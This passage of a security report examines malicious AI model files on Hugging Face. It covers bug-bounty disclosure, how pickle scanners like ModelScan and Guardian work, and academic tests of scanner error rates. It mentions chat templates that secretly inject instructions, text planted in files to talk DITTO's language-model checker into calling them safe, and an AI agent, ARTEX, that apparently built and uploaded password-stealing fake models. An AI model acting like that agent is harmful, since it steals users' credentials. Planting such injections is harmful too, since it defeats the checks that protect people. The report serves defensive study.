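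Even so, the result gives some support to huntr's caution. If model file flaws are fixed as slowly, publishing every report after 90 days would expose a lot of people. Publication also doesn't guarantee that defenders hear of a flaw. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the CVE numbers for AI flaws were missing from the US National Vulnerability Database, partly because the database had fallen behind. Many security tools rely on that database for alerts.

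In the study, reviews of AI reports took 85.7 days on average, although huntr's staff were supposed to step in if a maintainer hadn't responded within 45 days. Huntr's staff usually check model file reports themselves, which could make those reviews faster, but no review times for them are public. AI reports were also more likely than others to be marked "informative" or "not applicable". Ayala and Garcia suggest that reviewers may have been more critical of them, but weaker reports would have the same effect.

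Keeping flaws secret is harder to defend when the company also sells early knowledge of them. The journalist Michael Novinson (2023) reported that buying huntr would let Protect AI's customers learn of flaws weeks before the public. Swanson, then Protect AI's chief executive, told Novinson that the company would feed data from Hacktivity, huntr's list of reports, into its AI Radar product. Hacktivity's public list shows reports only after disclosure, so giving customers a head start would presumably require undisclosed reports too.

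A scanner that recognises an attack early protects people, so customers have an obvious reason to want one. But a longer delay before publication makes the early warnings more valuable, which gives the company a reason not to hurry. In the best-documented case, the Keras flaw, Protect AI says that Guardian warned users of the Hugging Face Hub, not just its own customers, about affected models before the flaw became public, although only paying customers could have Guardian block threats automatically. A publication deadline for model file reports, with extensions for flaws that developers are still fixing, would limit the company's incentive to delay.

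## How the reports feed Protect AI's scanners, and how well scanning works

Protect AI could warn Hub users about the Keras flaw before it became public because its scanner, Guardian, was already checking models there. In 2023, Protect AI had released ModelScan, a free, open-source scanner that runs on a user's own computer. It launched Guardian as a commercial product in January 2024 and described it as based on ModelScan, with added proprietary scanners, such as one for the Lambda layers in Keras models. Guardian can also act as a gateway between a company's staff and sites like the Hub and block any model that breaks the company's rules, while ModelScan only reports what it finds.

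Palo Alto Networks now sells model scanning as part of Prisma AIRS. ModelScan is still free, and researchers were still testing it in 2026.

### From a report to a warning

When a report like retr0reg's on llamafiles comes in, staff check that the attack works and write a detection rule, which tells the scanner what to look for in other files. Protect AI lists a rule for llamafiles, PAIT-LMAFL-300, among four groups of checks that it added between October 2024 and April 2025. The other three cover archive slip, Joblib files that run suspicious code, and backdoors in models for TensorFlow, another AI library. Protect AI doesn't say which report led to which rule, but retr0reg's finding probably led to the llamafile rule.

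Guardian then applies the rule to the Hub. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Third-party scanner*, Guardian scans the files in all public repositories, the folders where people publish their models. Hugging Face also runs its own scanners on these files. If Guardian finds a match, the model's page shows a warning, and users can read the details in Insights DB, Protect AI's public database of scan results.

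The engineer from the earlier example would see the warning when looking at the model's page, but someone who copies a line of Python from a tutorial may never visit that page, since the code can download the model by itself.

In April 2025 Protect AI said it had answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face in the previous 30 days, with a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. That is far too fast to read a file of several gigabytes, so most of the answers were probably stored results.

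### Reading a pickle without running it

To scan a PyTorch model, a scanner first has to find the pickle inside the ZIP archive. It then reads the pickle's instructions in order, without executing them, and records the name of each function they look up. The name is sometimes in the instruction itself and sometimes on the stack, so the scanner has to track what the stack would contain at that point.

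The scanner then compares the names with a list. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist of forbidden functions and lets anything else pass. Fickling, an open-source tool from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist of permitted functions and flags anything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on the Hub, uses both kinds of list.

A denylist scanner passes the pickle that prints "hello" unless somebody has forbidden Python's print function, whereas an allowlist scanner flags it unless somebody has permitted print. That permission is unlikely, because a model doesn't need to print anything to load. Allowlists therefore catch attacks nobody has seen before, but they also flag every harmless model that uses a function missing from the list.

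Both kinds of list have trouble with functions that have good and bad uses. Python's `getattr` fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many models in the YOLO family, which recognise objects in images, use it to rebuild their own components. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 21 models that the Hub had labelled "unsafe" and found all of them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` this way. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling each flagged all 21.

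### What the scan totals count

Protect AI reported that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about seven per flagged model.

Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, so these counts can include harmless models as well as malicious ones. A model that needs a custom layer to work can be counted alongside one that steals passwords. Protect AI takes this approach because attackers can disguise harmful code as something ordinary, so inspecting the code isn't enough to clear it. The rule is sensible for a bank that wants no outside code running on its machines, but much less useful for estimating how many attackers are on the Hub. Protect AI did not say how many of the 51,700 models it believed to be malicious.

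The total also depends on what the scanner can detect. In January 2024, Protect AI reported that over 3,300 of more than 400,000 models, or less than 1%, could run rogue code. The 2025 figures come to nearly 4% of repositories, if each flagged model was in a separate repository. Between the two reports, Guardian began scanning several more formats and gained many detection rules, so the rise doesn't show that the Hub became more dangerous.

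A much narrower search found only the five malicious GGUF models described earlier. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) describes how Malspark, a security project, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026. Although the title refers to victims, Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

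Malspark looked for chat templates that secretly add instructions to a conversation, and for data hidden after the end of the weights, where the software that runs the model never reads. ThreatRoundup puts the number of templates examined at 572,184. Malspark doesn't appear to have searched for harmful pickles, and it couldn't count models that Hugging Face had already removed. Five is therefore a minimum for the whole Hub, and 51,700 counts the models that could do something risky, so neither number measures the share of models on the Hub that are malicious.

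The Malspark case also shows why a hub has to scan a model again whenever its files change. The attacker behind two of the models uploaded them with a hidden Windows program and harmless chat templates, then days later added templates with instructions for users to run the program. Even then, antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the models. This is unsurprising for the pickle scanners, since GGUF files contain no pickle.

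Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face has since disabled all five models. The download count had reached 2,807 by then, and a copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another source of models for home computers.

### Independent tests

Measuring how often a scanner is wrong requires files already known to be harmless or malicious. Three academic teams have assembled collections of such files and tested scanners on them. Each team was also presenting its own tool, which gave it some reason to choose tests that suited that tool.

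The papers tested ModelScan, not Guardian. Two of them describe ModelScan as the scanner used on the Hub, but Hugging Face's documentation names Guardian. Guardian has more detection rules, including those based on huntr's reports, and may well do better, but the ModelScan results are the closest available evidence of how well it works.

Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 252 harmless models from 16 software libraries and 84 malicious ones, some found in the wild and some made for research. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious models. Five used functions not on its blocklist, and three loaded their harmful content from somewhere else. The last had harmful content after the point where ModelScan stopped reading, though loading the model normally would not have run that content.

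The team's own tool, PickleBall, is a restricted loader. It analyses the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions such a model should need, and permits only those. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a user needs to repeat it only when the library changes.

For *SafePickle* (2026), Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from the Hub. Their scanner calculates what share of a pickle's instructions are of each type, and a machine learning classifier judges the file from those shares, ignoring function names. The published percentages match a test on a fifth of the collection, in which the best classifier caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. With so few malicious files, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six percentage points.

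The largest collection, from Qin and colleagues, has 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. It includes most of the PickleBall collection, so the two tests are not fully independent. Their scanner, DITTO, lets the normal AI library find the pickle and then simulates loading it. Where the pickle would call a risky function, DITTO records the call and its arguments but does not run the function. A language model then checks the record to see whether the file does anything other than rebuild a model.

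For each tool, the table gives the share of malicious files missed and then the share of harmless files flagged. For the restricted loaders, the second figure is the share of harmless models that failed to load.

| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | Ohayon and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7%, 6.3% | 0%, 100% | 8.4%, 4.9% |
| PickleScan | – | 2.5%, 100% | 0%, 28.7% |
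| Fickling | – | 42.9%, 14.3% | 1.2%, 99.5% |
| SafePickle | – | 12.5%, 3.1% | – |
| DITTO | – | – | 0%, 0.7% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0%, 37.7% | – | – |
| PickleBall | 0%, 20.2% | – | – |

The results for ModelScan conflict. In the SafePickle study, Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged every harmless file, both in their own collection and in PickleBall's. Kellas and colleagues had found that it flagged only 6.3% of the harmless files in PickleBall's collection. Since Qin and colleagues also got a low figure, the 100% probably comes from how Ohayon and colleagues ran ModelScan or counted its alerts. Scanners often give graded warnings, and each team had to decide which ones to count. Those choices might also explain the very different results for Fickling.

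SafePickle did worse on unfamiliar files. When Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. The free scanner PickleScan caught 97% of the malicious files in PickleBall's collection and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones.

DITTO has the best figures in the table, but they depend on which language model it uses. The team used a DeepSeek model by default. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage. With one of Google's small Gemini models, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in a file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, which is encouraging but not conclusive. DITTO takes about four seconds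 per file, while the others take roughly a fifth of a second.

The table also leaves out files that a scanner couldn't process. In the test by Qin and colleagues, ModelScan completed only 79% of its scans. Working back from the published rates, it caught 76 of the 92 malicious files, passed seven as safe and failed to scan nine. Those nine are dangerous if the user loads them despite the failed scan.

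When malicious files are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings false. Suppose 10 in 10,000 pickle files are malicious. With the error rates Qin and colleagues measured, ModelScan would catch about nine of them and also flag about 490 harmless files, so around 98% of its warnings would be false. The real proportion of malicious files is unknown, but Ohayon and colleagues also say that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on the Hub are harmless. Users who see that many false alarms may well learn to ignore the warnings.

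### Scanning, restricted loading and refusing pickle

Researchers have repeatedly built files that scanners miss. Protect AI replies that its bounties exist to find such gaps. When Protect AI (2024) announced the partnership with Hugging Face, it invited anyone who thought Guardian had missed a threat to report it through huntr.

This reply has merit. One report can improve the scanning of every public model on the Hub, and paying for reports gives people who find a gap a reason not to sell it or keep it to themselves. But the rule comes only after somebody finds the gap, and an attacker may find it first. Kellas and colleagues consider the problem fundamental to denylists, because nobody can list every function that could do harm. Huntr's reports may have made Guardian considerably better, but Protect AI hasn't published error rates from before and after the reports.

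A restricted loader refuses every function that isn't on its approved list, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's restricted loader stopped all 84 malicious models. It also rejected 95 of the 252 harmless ones, but these all came from four of the 16 libraries, and it loaded every harmless model from the other 12. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, about 15% contained a model that the loader would reject.

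When the loader rejects a model that a user wants, the user can turn off the protection, but then has only the scanner's result and the publisher's reputation to judge whether the model is safe. PickleBall makes such rejections less common, but it still rejected a fifth of the harmless models.

Refusing pickle altogether is simpler, but it excludes models that come only as pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files, and that 21% had no other format. Qin and colleagues later found pickle in only 9.3% of repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The difference may overstate pickle's decline, because the later study covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the earlier one included older repositories. Developers of new projects seem to be choosing other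 formats, but people still download the older projects.

File counts from Ohayon and colleagues give the opposite impression, with more than 1.3 million pickle files uploaded to the Hub over two quarters and about 900,000 safetensors files. But a few projects that save many copies of a model can raise such totals a lot. The 929 repositories with pickle in the study by Qin and colleagues held 9,544 pickle files, about ten each.

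For most people, the sensible approach is to use safetensors where it is available, the restricted loader where it isn't, and a scan as an extra check. A clean scan is a weak reason to turn off the restricted loader. Scanners are more useful for problems that a pickle loader can't address, such as Keras configurations, unsafe archives and llamafiles, and for companies that must check thousands of models before anyone opens them.

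### An attack without weights

All three defences mainly address the file that holds the weights, but an attacker doesn't need one, as the fake models that JFrog found in November 2026 show. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog, whose scanner Hugging Face also uses, concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested them. The agent, ARTEX, is designed to attack computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

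The first model carried its password-stealing code in Python files that its configuration pointed to and in two pickle files. A scanner could examine the pickle files, and PyTorch's restricted loader would block them. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The code worked and published the agent's own access key and database password on the Hub.

About five hours later, the same account published the model without weights, and the Hub showed no warning. There was no pickle for a scanner to read or a restricted loader to block, and requiring safetensors would not have affected the Python code. A scanner could still catch such an attack by inspecting the configuration and Python files, but it would have to distinguish harmful code from the custom code that many legitimate models need.

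The simplest protection is to leave custom code turned off unless somebody has read it, and then to load only the exact version they read. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting servers download models from the Hub but not upload to it. That would have blocked this theft even after the code ran, because the code sent what it stole to the attacker's repository on the Hub.
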